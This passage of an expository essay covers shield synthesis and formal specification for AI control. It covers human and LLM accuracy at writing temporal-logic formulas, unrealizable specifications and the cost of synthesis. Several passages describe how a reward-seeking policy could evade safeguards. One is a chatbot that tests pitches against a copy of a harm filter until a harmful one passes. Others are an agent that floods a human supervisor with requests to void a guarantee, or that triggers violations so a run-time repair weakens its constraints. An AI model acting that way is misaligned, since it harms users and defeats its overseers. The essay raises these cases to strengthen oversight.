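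But the classifier is only a proxy for harm, and by Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being reliable once somebody optimises for it. Suppose a filter on a health chatbot catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful answers. A single harmful answer from a careless chatbot has a 0.1% chance of getting past it. Now suppose training has rewarded the chatbot for selling supplements, and its most persuasive pitches tell patients to give up their medicine. If it can try 10,000 of these pitches on a copy of the filter, about ten should pass. The chance that none passes is below 1 in 20,000 if the filter's errors are independent. The chatbot then sends a pitch that passed, and the patient stops taking the medicine even though the proof that the chatbot satisfied the formula is correct.

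The filter's error rate was an average over ordinary answers, but the search selected answers the filter got wrong. This can happen without intent to deceive. A policy that maximises reward behind a shield will move towards whatever the specification wrongly permits, if doing so earns a high reward. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate to withstand a strong optimiser. They also exclude open-ended goals. "Minimise emissions" rewards every further reduction, whereas "keep emissions below this limit" gives no further reward once the limit is met. Excluding open-ended goals removes the optimisation pressure that the specification creates, but not the pressure from the task's reward.

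Another problem with learning the whole specification from human behaviour, as a reward function, is that most sources of data fit several different reward functions. This ambiguity can persist even with unlimited data.

### How well people write and read formulas

Even at level 3, somebody has to write the formula correctly. Most of the evidence on this concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), the notation that G comes from. For example, the correct formula for the rule "once the alarm sounds, the door stays locked from then on" is G(alarm → G(locked)), where → means "if … then". Without the inner G, the door may open as soon as the alarm stops. Without the outer G, the rule applies only if the alarm is sounding at the first step.

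In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked people to translate English into linear temporal logic (LTL). Students who had studied LTL in class got 47% of their formulas wrong, and researchers who had used it, most of them in formal methods, got 28% wrong. The most common error was leaving out the operator G, which means "always". Both groups did better at reading formulas, with error rates of 23 to 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers. Some wrong answers fitted a reasonable alternative reading of the English, and tools that check a formula's meaning might have caught others. Still, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues found a similar error rate in a later survey at a specialist symposium, where attendees and their colleagues got 34% of their formulas wrong (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*).

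An auditor has to judge whether a finished specification is good enough. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 people could do this for a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each participant saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved everything would have scored about 50%. Participants mostly recognised the valid specifications, but they also approved too many that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous error for an auditor. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formula into English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference.

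Hurley and colleagues then tried a teaching method on 55 people in a similar game. Some participants had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a specification before approving it, or one losing path that satisfied it before rejecting it. Accuracy was 66 to 67% with this exercise and 62% without it, against 50% for guessing, and the difference was not significant. Most participants in both studies were members of the public with brief training, so professionals with better tools and more time should do better, but they would also face far longer specifications.

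### How well language models do it

Language models could take over writing the specifications. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,475 generated formulas, each described in four English versions, and counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original formula. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68 to 69% right and GPT-5.5 got 63 to 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. On a robot task, where the model also had to connect the words to coloured regions on a map, Claude's score dropped to 48%.

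The mistakes arose in translating the requirements, a step that no one could prove correct. The rest of the pipeline rarely failed. The software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated requirements it supported, and every one of those controllers met its specification.

These scores probably understate how well a model can help an engineer. The formulas were random, some with nine nested temporal operators, and stronger models have since appeared. Some of the English requirements were also wrong because language models had paraphrased them inaccurately. After people reviewed the suspicious cases and corrected 29% of the paraphrases, average scores rose by about ten percentage points. The models made these errors despite instructions to preserve the exact meaning, which is itself a reason for caution.

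Other studies find that well-formed formulas often have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a system whose output was syntactically correct 94% of the time but had the intended meaning only 28% of the time. *GinSign* (2025) found that an earlier system got the logical structure right in every test. Once each term also had to refer to the right object, its accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights and 39% for a warehouse. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of language-model agents, call specification the bottleneck for this reason.

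Several projects try to make such errors easier to catch. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model explain each formula in plain English, but the explanation may describe the intended requirement instead of the formula the model wrote. Bayat and colleagues therefore ask the user to confirm a sentence that fixed grammatical rules generate from the formula, and treat the model's explanation only as a reading aid. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example runs that satisfy or violate each requirement, so a program can test a translation without a human auditor.

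### Auditing when proof is cheap

In ARIA's 2026 programme thesis, Ammann argues that as AI produces more proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A small program can check the proofs, but people have to audit the specifications, and that work grows with every new system. ARIA is funding tools to help the auditors, for example by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also wants ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks, since a flawless formula can still encode a level of risk they would reject.

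Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. For the alarm rule, software can compare the versions with and without the inner G and produce a run that satisfies only one of them, in which the alarm sounds, then stops, and then the door opens. The owner then only has to decide whether that run is acceptable. This should be easier than judging a formula, and easier than Hurley and colleagues' exercise, in which people had to come up with such runs themselves. The method works only if the correct version is among the candidates.

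An adversarial trial would test more directly than surveys can whether the harms that matter can be written as a specification. One team would write a specification for a real service, such as a pharmacy's advice line, and audit it with the best tools available. A second team would train a strong optimiser to do as much damage as possible in simulation while satisfying the specification, and doctors who had not seen the specification would judge the results. If the optimiser kept finding harmful advice after several rounds of repairs to the specification, gatekeepers should not rely on learned definitions of harm in that field. If it stopped finding any while the specification still allowed most useful answers, sceptics such as Dickson would have to concede part of their argument. Researchers could also make a first estimate of how much of the danger a specification can cover by counting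 how many recorded AI incidents would have broken a rule that someone could plausibly have written beforehand.

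## What happens when no controller can meet the specification?

A specification can state exactly what people want and still be unrealizable, meaning that no controller can satisfy it against every environment behaviour the model allows. Synthesis tools detect this during normal synthesis. If the starting state lies outside the winning region, the environment has a winning strategy, as *INPROVF* (2025) explains. This counterstrategy answers each of the controller's moves so that the specification fails. It works against every possible sequence of moves, so a better policy cannot help.

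Engineers can use a counterstrategy to diagnose the problem, because it shows how the environment could force a violation of the specification. They can then add an assumption that rules out this behaviour, weaken the specification or accept a small risk of failure.

### A cart with slipping brakes

Suppose the brakes of the cart from the first section can slip, so that whenever the controller brakes, the environment can keep the speed unchanged for that step. If this can happen at every step, the counterstrategy is to make the brakes slip every time. A cart at speed 1 then rolls at least one unit per step whatever the controller does, and it hits the wall from any distance. The backward computation adds speed 1 at d = 0 in the first round, at d = 1 in the second, and so on to the end of the track. Only the states at speed 0 remain, so the shield never lets the cart move.

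A controller can satisfy "never hit the wall" for a cart that starts at rest by keeping it there. The specification becomes unrealizable if the cart must also deliver something further along the track.

Now suppose the brakes slip at most once. The model must record whether the slip has happened. After the slip, the original stopping distances of v(v − 1)/2 apply. Before it, the worst case is an immediate slip, in which the cart travels v units without slowing down and then needs its usual stopping distance, for a total of v + v(v − 1)/2 = v(v + 1)/2.

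| Brakes | Distance needed at speed 1 | At speed 2 | At speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slip | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Slip at most once | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| May slip at every step | No distance is enough | No distance is enough | No distance is enough |

A third model gives each braking step an independent 0.1 probability of slipping. A cart at speed 2 and distance 1 crashes if the first step slips, because it moves 2 units. If the brakes grip, it reaches d = 0 at speed 1 and crashes if the second step slips. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. More distance reduces the risk quickly, to about 0.02 at distance 3 and 0.002 at distance 5, but never to zero.

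### Assuming a better-behaved environment

"The brakes slip at most once" is an assumption about the environment. Designers often write such assumptions in a form of temporal logic called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1:

(environment assumptions) → (controller guarantees).

In a GR(1) specification, the assumptions and the guarantees may each include conditions on the starting state, rules for every step, and conditions that must hold infinitely often, written GF p for a condition p. The controller has to meet its guarantees only in environments that satisfy the assumptions. GR(1) is popular because it can express many practical requirements and is much easier to solve than temporal logic in general.

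Software can also propose the missing assumptions. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes an algorithm that computes a counterstrategy, generates assumptions that would exclude it, adds one and checks again, which may take more than one round. For the cart, assuming that the brakes grip infinitely often excludes a counterstrategy in which they always slip. But the environment can still make them slip until the cart has crashed and let them grip afterwards, so the specification remains unrealizable for a moving cart until a further assumption limits the number of slips.

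*Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) narrows the search for assumptions by first isolating an unrealizable core, a part of the specification that cannot be met even by itself. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) favours the weakest sufficient assumptions, so that the controller works in the widest range of environments. All these methods select an assumption because it lets a controller meet the specification, so an engineer still has to check whether real brakes satisfy it.

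### Winning by breaking the assumption

A statement of the form "if A, then G" is also true when A is false, so a controller can satisfy such a specification by making the assumption A false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

Synthesis tools can produce controllers that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes two robots in a small maze with a passage that only one can use at a time. The controlled robot must keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. The standard tool produced a controller that parks in one of the other robot's corners forever, instead of waiting for the other robot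 to clear the passage. The other robot can then no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the specification holds, even though the controlled robot has stopped visiting its own corners. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a synthesized controller that made a physical toy forklift stop permanently for a similar reason.

The problem mainly affects liveness. Bloem and colleagues explain that GR(1) tools require the controller to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. A controller therefore cannot break a safety guarantee now and force the environment to break an assumption later. But it can put off meeting a liveness guarantee forever, because no finite delay violates it.

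One way to prevent this is to allow only assumptions that the environment can fulfil whatever the controller does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) and *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) both set such a condition. It would exclude the assumption in the maze, however, because a robot in the passage can always block the other one. Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption but require that, at every point in a run, the controller leaves the environment some way to fulfil its liveness assumptions.

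In all five mazes where blocking was possible, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocked the other robot. The new algorithm never did, but it was about ten times slower, taking 201 seconds instead of 21 on a maze with 20 rows. It also assumes a very flexible environment. If the other robot has to return to its starting corner to recharge, for example, a controller that leaves only the way forward open still blocks it.

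Assumptions can also fail without the controller causing it. Bloem and colleagues describe an air traffic system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the specification no longer requires anything, and the system may stop serving planes altogether. They argue that a good controller should still keep its guarantees as far as it can. Some synthesis methods tolerate up to k violations between violation-free periods that are long enough for recovery. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) shows how to build controllers that help the environment meet the assumptions and keep trying to satisfy the specification when they cannot guarantee it in the worst case.

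### Repairing the specification during operation

Another response to a failed assumption is to change the specification while the system is running. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run at the next step if the water is high, and it must be off at the next step if there is methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules contradict each other and the shield has no permitted action.

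The repair works as follows:

1. A monitor detects that the environment has violated an assumption and pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions so that they fit what has just happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees are still realizable. If they are, it computes a new shield.
4. If they are not, the tool produces a counterstrategy. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and the tool computes a shield for the result.

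For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping at high water only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted to guarantee that high water always clears eventually. The realizability check showed that this was impossible if methane could stay forever, so they added the assumption that the mine is free of methane for two steps in a row infinitely often. Without the check, the designers might have relied on this assumption unknowingly.

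Each policy was trained under the original assumption and then tested in a mine where the assumption could fail. For the learned policies, the table shows averages over ten training runs. Success means keeping the repaired rules, and a reward closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Success in the test | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized from the original specification | 0% | −821 |
| Synthesized from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |
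| Learned policy without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learned policy with a fixed shield for both original rules | 0% | −747 |
| Learned policy with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The adaptive shield replaced about 19% of the policy's actions in the test. Policies trained to respect constraints by two standard methods followed the rules during training but succeeded only about 1% of the time once the assumption failed.

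The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine has limited oxygen. The shield was designed for oxygen to fall by one unit per step, but in the test it fell twice as fast below a certain level. Fixed shields based on the original rate almost always failed. The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied in every test and dropped only the goals that had become unreachable. Its average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct oxygen rule from the start and 20 to 22 for the two constrained training methods.

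Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable and fits the observed events, but it may still be unacceptable. Suppose the cart's shield assumes at most one slip, and the cart starts braking at speed 3 when it is 6 units from the wall. Two slips in a row bring it to the wall, still at speed 3. No controller can now prevent a crash, so any realizable specification has to permit one. Repair helps when recovery is still possible after the first violation, as it was in the mine and the game.

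Several repairs may also be possible. The mine specification would also be realizable if the pump had to run at high water even when methane is present. Logic alone cannot determine whether a flood is worse than an explosion. Because the method produces readable rules, a person could check that choice, but the agent would have to wait for the answer.

### Checking realizability for real robots

The cart has a small number of speeds and positions, whereas a robot's speed and position vary continuously. Many shields for such robots have no guarantee that a safe action exists in every state. Designers sometimes assume that the robot can fall back on a default action such as stopping, but this isn't always possible.

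In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check before deployment whether any controller can meet the specification. They write specifications in an extension of temporal logic that includes real numbers. In general, a realizability check for this logic may never finish. They prove that it always finishes if the current state and the chosen action determine the next values of the relevant variables. The cart with slipping brakes does not meet this condition.

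The main test is a robot that navigates unknown surroundings with a laser distance sensor. One set of rules forbids turns and movements that would cause a collision. These rules alone can leave the robot swinging back and forth, so another rule forbids it from repeating an action it recently took in the same position. In a tight corner, the two kinds of rule together can forbid every action.

Ordinary tests can fail to reveal that a specification is unrealizable. Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each of several versions of the repetition rule. With a memory of 100 steps, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 episodes when the rule distinguished actions very coarsely, in 30 when it distinguished them somewhat more finely, and in none when it distinguished them more finely still. But the formal check showed that even the last version was unrealizable.

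With a version that passed the check, the shield eliminated collisions for four trained policies that had collided in 1 to 4% of runs without it. A fifth policy, which had lost its sensor data, collided in 78% of runs without a shield. The collision rules reduced this to zero and raised its success rate from 22 to 40%. With the repetition rule and a method for choosing the safe action closest to the policy's own, its success rate reached 69%, but it again collided in about 1% of runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that fell between the laser beams.

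### Accepting a stated risk

If the brakes may slip at any step but rarely do, a designer can allow a small probability of a crash. The environment model is then a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The limit on the crash probability usually has to apply to a finite mission. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that an event with a small chance of happening at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so a limit over unlimited time would be nearly as strict as forbidding all risk.

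Enforcing such a limit is surprisingly hard. The probabilistic shields in the drone experiments do not do it, and neither do δ-shields, a related type that blocks an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an unavoidable 10% risk and two optional risks of 10% each. With one of the optional risks, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. With both, it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Under a limit of 20%, the second optional risk is acceptable only if the policy did not take the first. A shield that uses only the current state cannot make this distinction.

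A shield with a memory can, but it faces a more fundamental problem. A shield that forbids all risk can be both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that it makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that, for every risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state process for which no shield is both.

The proof for a threshold of 50% uses a simple example. A coin toss sends a robot into room 1 or room 2, and each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster. A policy that would use the dangerous door in only one of the rooms has a 50% risk of disaster, so it is safe by this standard, while a policy that would use it in both has a 100% risk.

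Suppose the robot is in room 1 and the policy selects the dangerous door. If the shield blocks that door, it interferes with a safe policy that would have used the safe door in room 2. If the shield allows it, it has to block the dangerous door in room 2, because otherwise a policy could use both and exceed the limit. But then it interferes with a safe policy that uses the dangerous door only in room 2. The example extends to other thresholds if the first step can also lead directly to safety or disaster, with probabilities chosen so that one dangerous door just meets the limit and two exceed it.

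The difficulty is that the total risk depends on what the policy would do in every possible run, while the shield observes only one. It therefore has to make some assumption about the others. Heck and colleagues study three types of shield:

| Shield | How it treats the other room | Dangerous doors it allows | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Assumes the policy would choose the safe door there | Both | 100% |
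| Pessimistic | Assumes the policy would choose the dangerous door there | Neither | 0% |
| Saturated | Has a fixed division of the permitted risk between the rooms | For example, only the one in room 1 | 50% |

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk the policy has chosen to take. The total is the sum of p(q − m) over all steps so far, where p is the probability of having reached that step, m is the lowest achievable risk from there, and q is the lowest achievable risk after the policy's choice. The shield allows a choice if the total stays within the difference between the threshold and the lowest risk achievable from the start. Choosing the dangerous door in either room gives a total of 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, so the shield allows both dangerous doors. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not make every policy safe. The pessimistic shield does, but it also blocks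 many harmless choices.

A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy. Such shields always exist, and there are usually many, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm that computes one directly. They approach one by starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions, then taking choices from a log of the policy's behaviour and adding each one if the enlarged shield is still safe. The order matters, because adding a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a better one.

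The shield can also learn during operation, but it may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it could allow the dangerous door whenever the robot was in room 1 and also whenever it was in room 2. Each change would look safe on its own, but the robot would face disaster every time.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery tasks. The table shows results for policies trained without regard to safety, under a risk limit of 20%. Each cell for a shield gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the policy's actions that the shield allowed.

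| Task | Risk without a shield | Shield that allows only the safest actions | δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 12.5%, 74% | 12.5%, 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 9.7%, 91% |
| Smaller drone task | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 20.0%, 66% |
| Larger drone task | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20.0%, 74% |

The δ-shield here is a variant that caps the increase in risk at a fixed amount instead of a factor. In two of the four tasks it never intervened, and the risk exceeded the limit. In the larger drone task it was safer and more permissive than the new shield, but nothing guaranteed that result. The shields built from logs always kept the risk within the limit, but for policies that chose actions at random, they often allowed little more than the strictest shield.

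The shields that learned during operation were only slightly less permissive than those built from logs. They handled at least 700 decisions per second on models with up to 87,000 states. All these guarantees require complete knowledge of the states and their probabilities.

### Making good things happen

Liveness properties are hard to enforce with a shield even when the specification is realizable. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: liveness rarely has a permissive strategy that is easy to describe, and the shield only ever observes a finite part of the run.

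The shield in the mine avoids both difficulties because it only blocks actions after which high water could never clear, and doesn't make the policy clear the water. Koenighofer and colleagues also mention assigning a penalty to each violation and each intervention, then looking for a good balance between the two.

Anand and colleagues enforce the property itself. Their method uses a map of the possible moves to compute a template, which records where progress is necessary and which moves would provide it. Most learned policies assign a probability to each action, and the shield increases the probability of the moves that make progress. A person can adjust how strongly it does this during operation. For instance, the shield can push a robot firmly towards its charging station when the battery is nearly empty, and let it mostly follow its own policy when the battery is full.

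If every state in the winning region can be reached from every other, a weak enough push keeps the policy's reward as close as desired to the best it could earn without a shield. But a weak push may also cause a long wait, since the guarantee sets no deadline. If the delay matters, specifying a deadline is better, though this may make the requirement unrealizable.

### What this means for a general-purpose agent

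The environment of an agent that handles email, money and software includes other people, other programs and attackers. An accurate model has to let them do almost anything, which makes many requirements about outcomes unrealizable. No agent can guarantee that a customer never loses money, because a bank may collapse or a thief may steal a password. Requirements about the agent's own actions are much easier to meet. The agent can always obey "never send a payment above £1,000 without approval" by not sending one, so the environment has no counterstrategy. Dalrymple's sample specification is also realizable, because an AI that does nothing satisfies it.

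Assumptions become more dangerous as the agent gains more influence over them. Suppose a shield's guarantee assumes that a human supervisor answers every request within an hour. A policy that sends thousands of requests can make this assumption false and so void the guarantee, even if nobody intended it to. The method of Majumdar and colleagues would help only if the model included the effect of the requests on the supervisor. It is safer to rely on facts that the agent cannot change, such as account permissions it has no means of altering.

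Run-time repair creates a similar incentive. In the method of Georgescu and colleagues, a repair can weaken the guarantees but never strengthen them. A policy that earns more reward under weaker guarantees may learn to cause the violations that trigger a repair. Any repair that weakens an important guarantee should therefore require a person's approval, and the agent needs a safe way to wait for it.

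Heck and colleagues' theorem limits the idea that nobody has to understand the policy. If the specification allows no risk, a shield can ignore what the policy would have done in other circumstances. If the specification allows some risk, a safe shield has to block some safe policies, and somebody has to decide where the agent may take the permitted risk. For a drone, that means deciding how close it may fly to each building. For a general-purpose agent, it could mean weighing a small chance of leaking a client's records against a small chance of deleting them, and nobody has reliable probabilities for either.

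## Can synthesis scale to the systems that matter?

Even when some controller can meet a specification, an algorithm still has to find it. The cart from the first section has 44 states on a 10-unit track, so a person could solve its safety game on paper. A computer can handle billions of states, but each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of states.

### Where the cost comes from

The backward computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. If a model divides each variable into 100 cells, one variable gives 100 states, two give 10,000, and each further variable multiplies the total by 100. The table assumes one bit of memory per state and a computer that processes 10 million states a second.

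| Variables | States | Memory | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 125 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 125 gigabytes | 28 hours |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 12.5 million terabytes | About 317,000 years |

A model of a drone's flight needs about 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation. Dividing each variable's range into 100 cells gives 10²⁴ states. Better hardware barely helps, because a computer with 100 times the speed and memory can handle only one more variable. Halving the width of every cell for greater precision multiplies the number of states by 64 with 6 variables and by 1,024 with 10.

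Koenighofer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the best shielding methods handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. A billion states corresponds to between four and five variables if each is divided into 100 cells, or about 30 variables if each is an on/off switch.

### Harder versions of the problem

Synthesis is harder for all of linear temporal logic, including liveness, than for the safety game. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. It grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ), which goes from 4 billion to 18 billion billion when n goes from 5 to 6. One exponential arises because an automaton for the formula has to track which parts of it are still to be fulfilled. The other arises because the controller has to act without knowing future inputs, so it has to track all the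 states the automaton might be in.

GR(1), the fragment from the previous section, avoids this. Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar showed in 2006 how to solve it in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Supervisory control has the same difficulty with plants built from many parts. Twenty machines with five states each have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, joint states. Kurt Rohloff and Stéphane Lafortune proved in 2005 that many control problems for such plants are PSPACE-complete when the input is a small description of each part. An algorithm that never builds the joint model may therefore need little memory, but almost certainly no algorithm is fast on every plant.

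Hidden information makes synthesis even harder. A controller that can't observe the state has to track the set of states the system might be in, and 44 states have about 17.6 trillion non-empty subsets. John Reif showed in 1984 that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Good engineering can still make synthesis much faster on particular problems. The tool in *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026), which handles tasks of finite length, was on average 28 to 127 times faster than the best earlier tool on three families of benchmarks.

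No algorithm can solve the general synthesis problem when several controllers each see only part of the system and can't share what they see. Pnueli and Rosner proved this in 1990 for temporal logic, and Stavros Tripakis proved a similar result for decentralised supervisors in 2004. A designer who wants a separate shield on each of many cooperating machines therefore has to restrict how they interact or let them communicate.

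### What the tools manage

These are worst cases, and many practical specifications are much easier. The best public measure is SYNTCOMP, an annual competition for synthesis tools. In 2025 its temporal-logic track had 1,586 specifications, and a tool could use up to 60 minutes and 160 gigabytes of memory on each. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295, or about 82% each.

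Specifications vary widely in difficulty. *SemML 2.0* (2026) reports a comparison on almost the same set, in which every tool solved 924 specifications in under 10 seconds and no tool solved 128 of them within 30 minutes. Size often separates the two groups. For example, one specification in the competition describes a circuit that waits until each of n clients has sent a signal, and the organisers include it for ten values of n up to 27. *Natural Synthesis* (Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 families of specifications that vary in size like this and set each to the largest size in the competition. The two leading tools solved only 19.

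Synthesis has also had little uptake in the hardware industry, which Schmitt and colleagues attribute largely to its reputation for high complexity and to a lack of tools that scale to industrial designs. It has progressed further with supervisory controllers for Dutch locks, bridges and tunnels. An installation with 50 two-position devices has about 10¹⁵ combinations of positions, but engineers can exploit the fact that most rules concern only a few devices.

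### Paying less and getting less

Every way of reducing the computation that synthesis needs sacrifices something. The one that sacrifices the least is leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Dropping 4 variables out of 10 on the 100-cell grid shrinks the model by a factor of 100 million. Designers can also safely drop a variable that does affect safety if the model allows it to take any value at every step, but the result may be useless. For example, if the model of the slipping cart doesn't record whether the brakes have already slipped, it has to allow a slip at every step, so the shield never lets the cart move.

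A symbolic representation stores a set of states as a formula instead of a list. On a track a million units long, the cart has about 4 million states, but the formula for its winning region is still d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. Many tools use binary decision diagrams, compact flow charts for true-or-false functions that Randal Bryant made practical in 1986. How much they compress a set depends on how regular it is. Bryant proved in 1991 that a diagram for multiplying two numbers grows exponentially with their length, however one orders the variables. Designers can't reliably predict how long a symbolic method will take, since a small change to a model can make a fast computation impractically slow.

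### Looking only at the near future

An online shield runs alongside the system and examines only the states it could reach within the next few steps, instead of solving the whole game in advance. If no variable can change by more than one cell per step, each can reach at most seven cells within three steps. With 10 variables, the shield has to examine at most 7¹⁰ states, or about 282 million, instead of 10²⁰.

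However, the horizon has to be long enough. For the cart at speed 2 and distance 5, even looking two steps ahead does not rule out the fatal acceleration, because the crash comes on the third step. A drone that must keep enough battery to get home may need a horizon of 20 minutes, or 12,000 steps at ten decisions a second. Black-box Simplex avoids this problem because each of its escape plans ends in a permanently safe state.

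### Many small shields

Designers can also compute several small shields and run them together. Ten drones on a grid of 400 cells have 400¹⁰, or about 10²⁶, joint positions. A shield for one pair of drones has to cover 160,000 joint positions, and shields for all 45 pairs cover 7.2 million in total.

Shields that are each correct may conflict. Suppose a drone flies between two others in a narrow street. The shield that keeps it clear of the left-hand drone lets it move only right, and the shield that keeps it clear of the right-hand drone lets it move only left. No action satisfies both shields, although each allows one. Supervisors have a milder form of this problem. Because they only disable controllable events, two of them together still satisfy both safety specifications, but they may disable every available event and leave the plant stuck.

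One remedy is to agree in advance on rules that keep the parts from interfering with each other, such as giving each drone its own altitude. Each drone then can't use most of the airspace, even when no other drone is there. Such rules work well for a lock or a factory, where engineers design the parts to be separable. They are less promising for an agent whose tasks combine email, payments and code.

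### Numbers without a grid

A grid is a poor way to represent a requirement such as "the dose must not exceed the prescribed limit", because the numbers may have no natural range. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) lets specifications contain comparisons between numbers, and translates those specifications into ordinary temporal logic that existing tools can handle.

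In the paper's running example, the environment picks an integer x at each step and the system picks an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is at least 10, the current y must be no greater than x. There are infinitely many integers, but the rules use only three comparisons, x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x. Two values of x are therefore equivalent if they let the system bring about the same combinations of true and false. If x is 8 or less, the system can choose from three combinations. If x is 9, it loses one of them, because no integer is both greater than 9 and at most 9. If x is 10 or more, it has a different set of three. This reduces the infinite game to one with three kinds of environment move, which a controller can win by always playing y = 10.

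The work now grows with the number of comparisons, as it did before with the number of cells. Three comparisons have 8 combinations of true and false, which give 2⁸ = 256 conceivable sets of combinations to check. Ten comparisons have 1,024 combinations and 2¹⁰²⁴ conceivable sets. Each comparison also covers values at a single step, so the logic doesn't by itself describe motion, where the next distance depends on the current one. The method therefore suits rules with rich data and simple dynamics. When the policy outputs an unsafe number, the shield can search for the safe number that best meets a stated objective, such as staying close to the policy's output.

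### Certificates that avoid counting states

The approach with the most potential replaces the list of safe states with a formula that a computer can check one step at a time. For the cart, let B = d − v(v − 1)/2, the distance it has to spare. When the cart brakes, its speed falls to v − 1 and it moves v − 1 units, so the new value is

d − (v − 1) − (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 = d − v(v − 1)/2.

Braking leaves B unchanged, so if B is at least 0 when braking begins, it stays at least 0 until the cart stops. Since d is never smaller than B, the cart never hits the wall. This argument covers every speed and track length without listing individual states.

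A neural network may be able to learn such a formula as follows:

1. The network assigns a number to each state, and training on sampled states pushes the numbers towards the required pattern. Dangerous states should get negative values, and no allowed step should lead from a non-negative value to a negative one.
2. A checker searches the whole state space, not just the samples, for a state that breaks the pattern.
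3. If it finds one, that state joins the training data and the process repeats. If it proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

Ammann lists several such certificates in ARIA's 2026 thesis, including some for systems with random behaviour, but reports no results from them.

Failure to learn a certificate doesn't show that none exists, because a better network might have found one. The backward computation, by contrast, always gives a definite answer for a finite model. A learned certificate may also cover only part of the winning region, which makes the shield stricter than it needs to be. Checking a certificate can also take a great deal of computation, since the checker has to verify a neural network at every point of a high-dimensional space.

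### Language models as synthesis tools

Checking a given controller against a temporal-logic formula is hard, but in theory much easier than finding a controller that satisfies the formula. Only finding one takes doubly exponential time. An AI could therefore propose controllers and a checker verify them. In the spring of 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether AI's guesses are good enough for this to work.

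*Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared language models with conventional tools on four kinds of synthesis. The conventional tools beat or roughly matched GPT-5, and were faster in every domain on much weaker hardware. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem.

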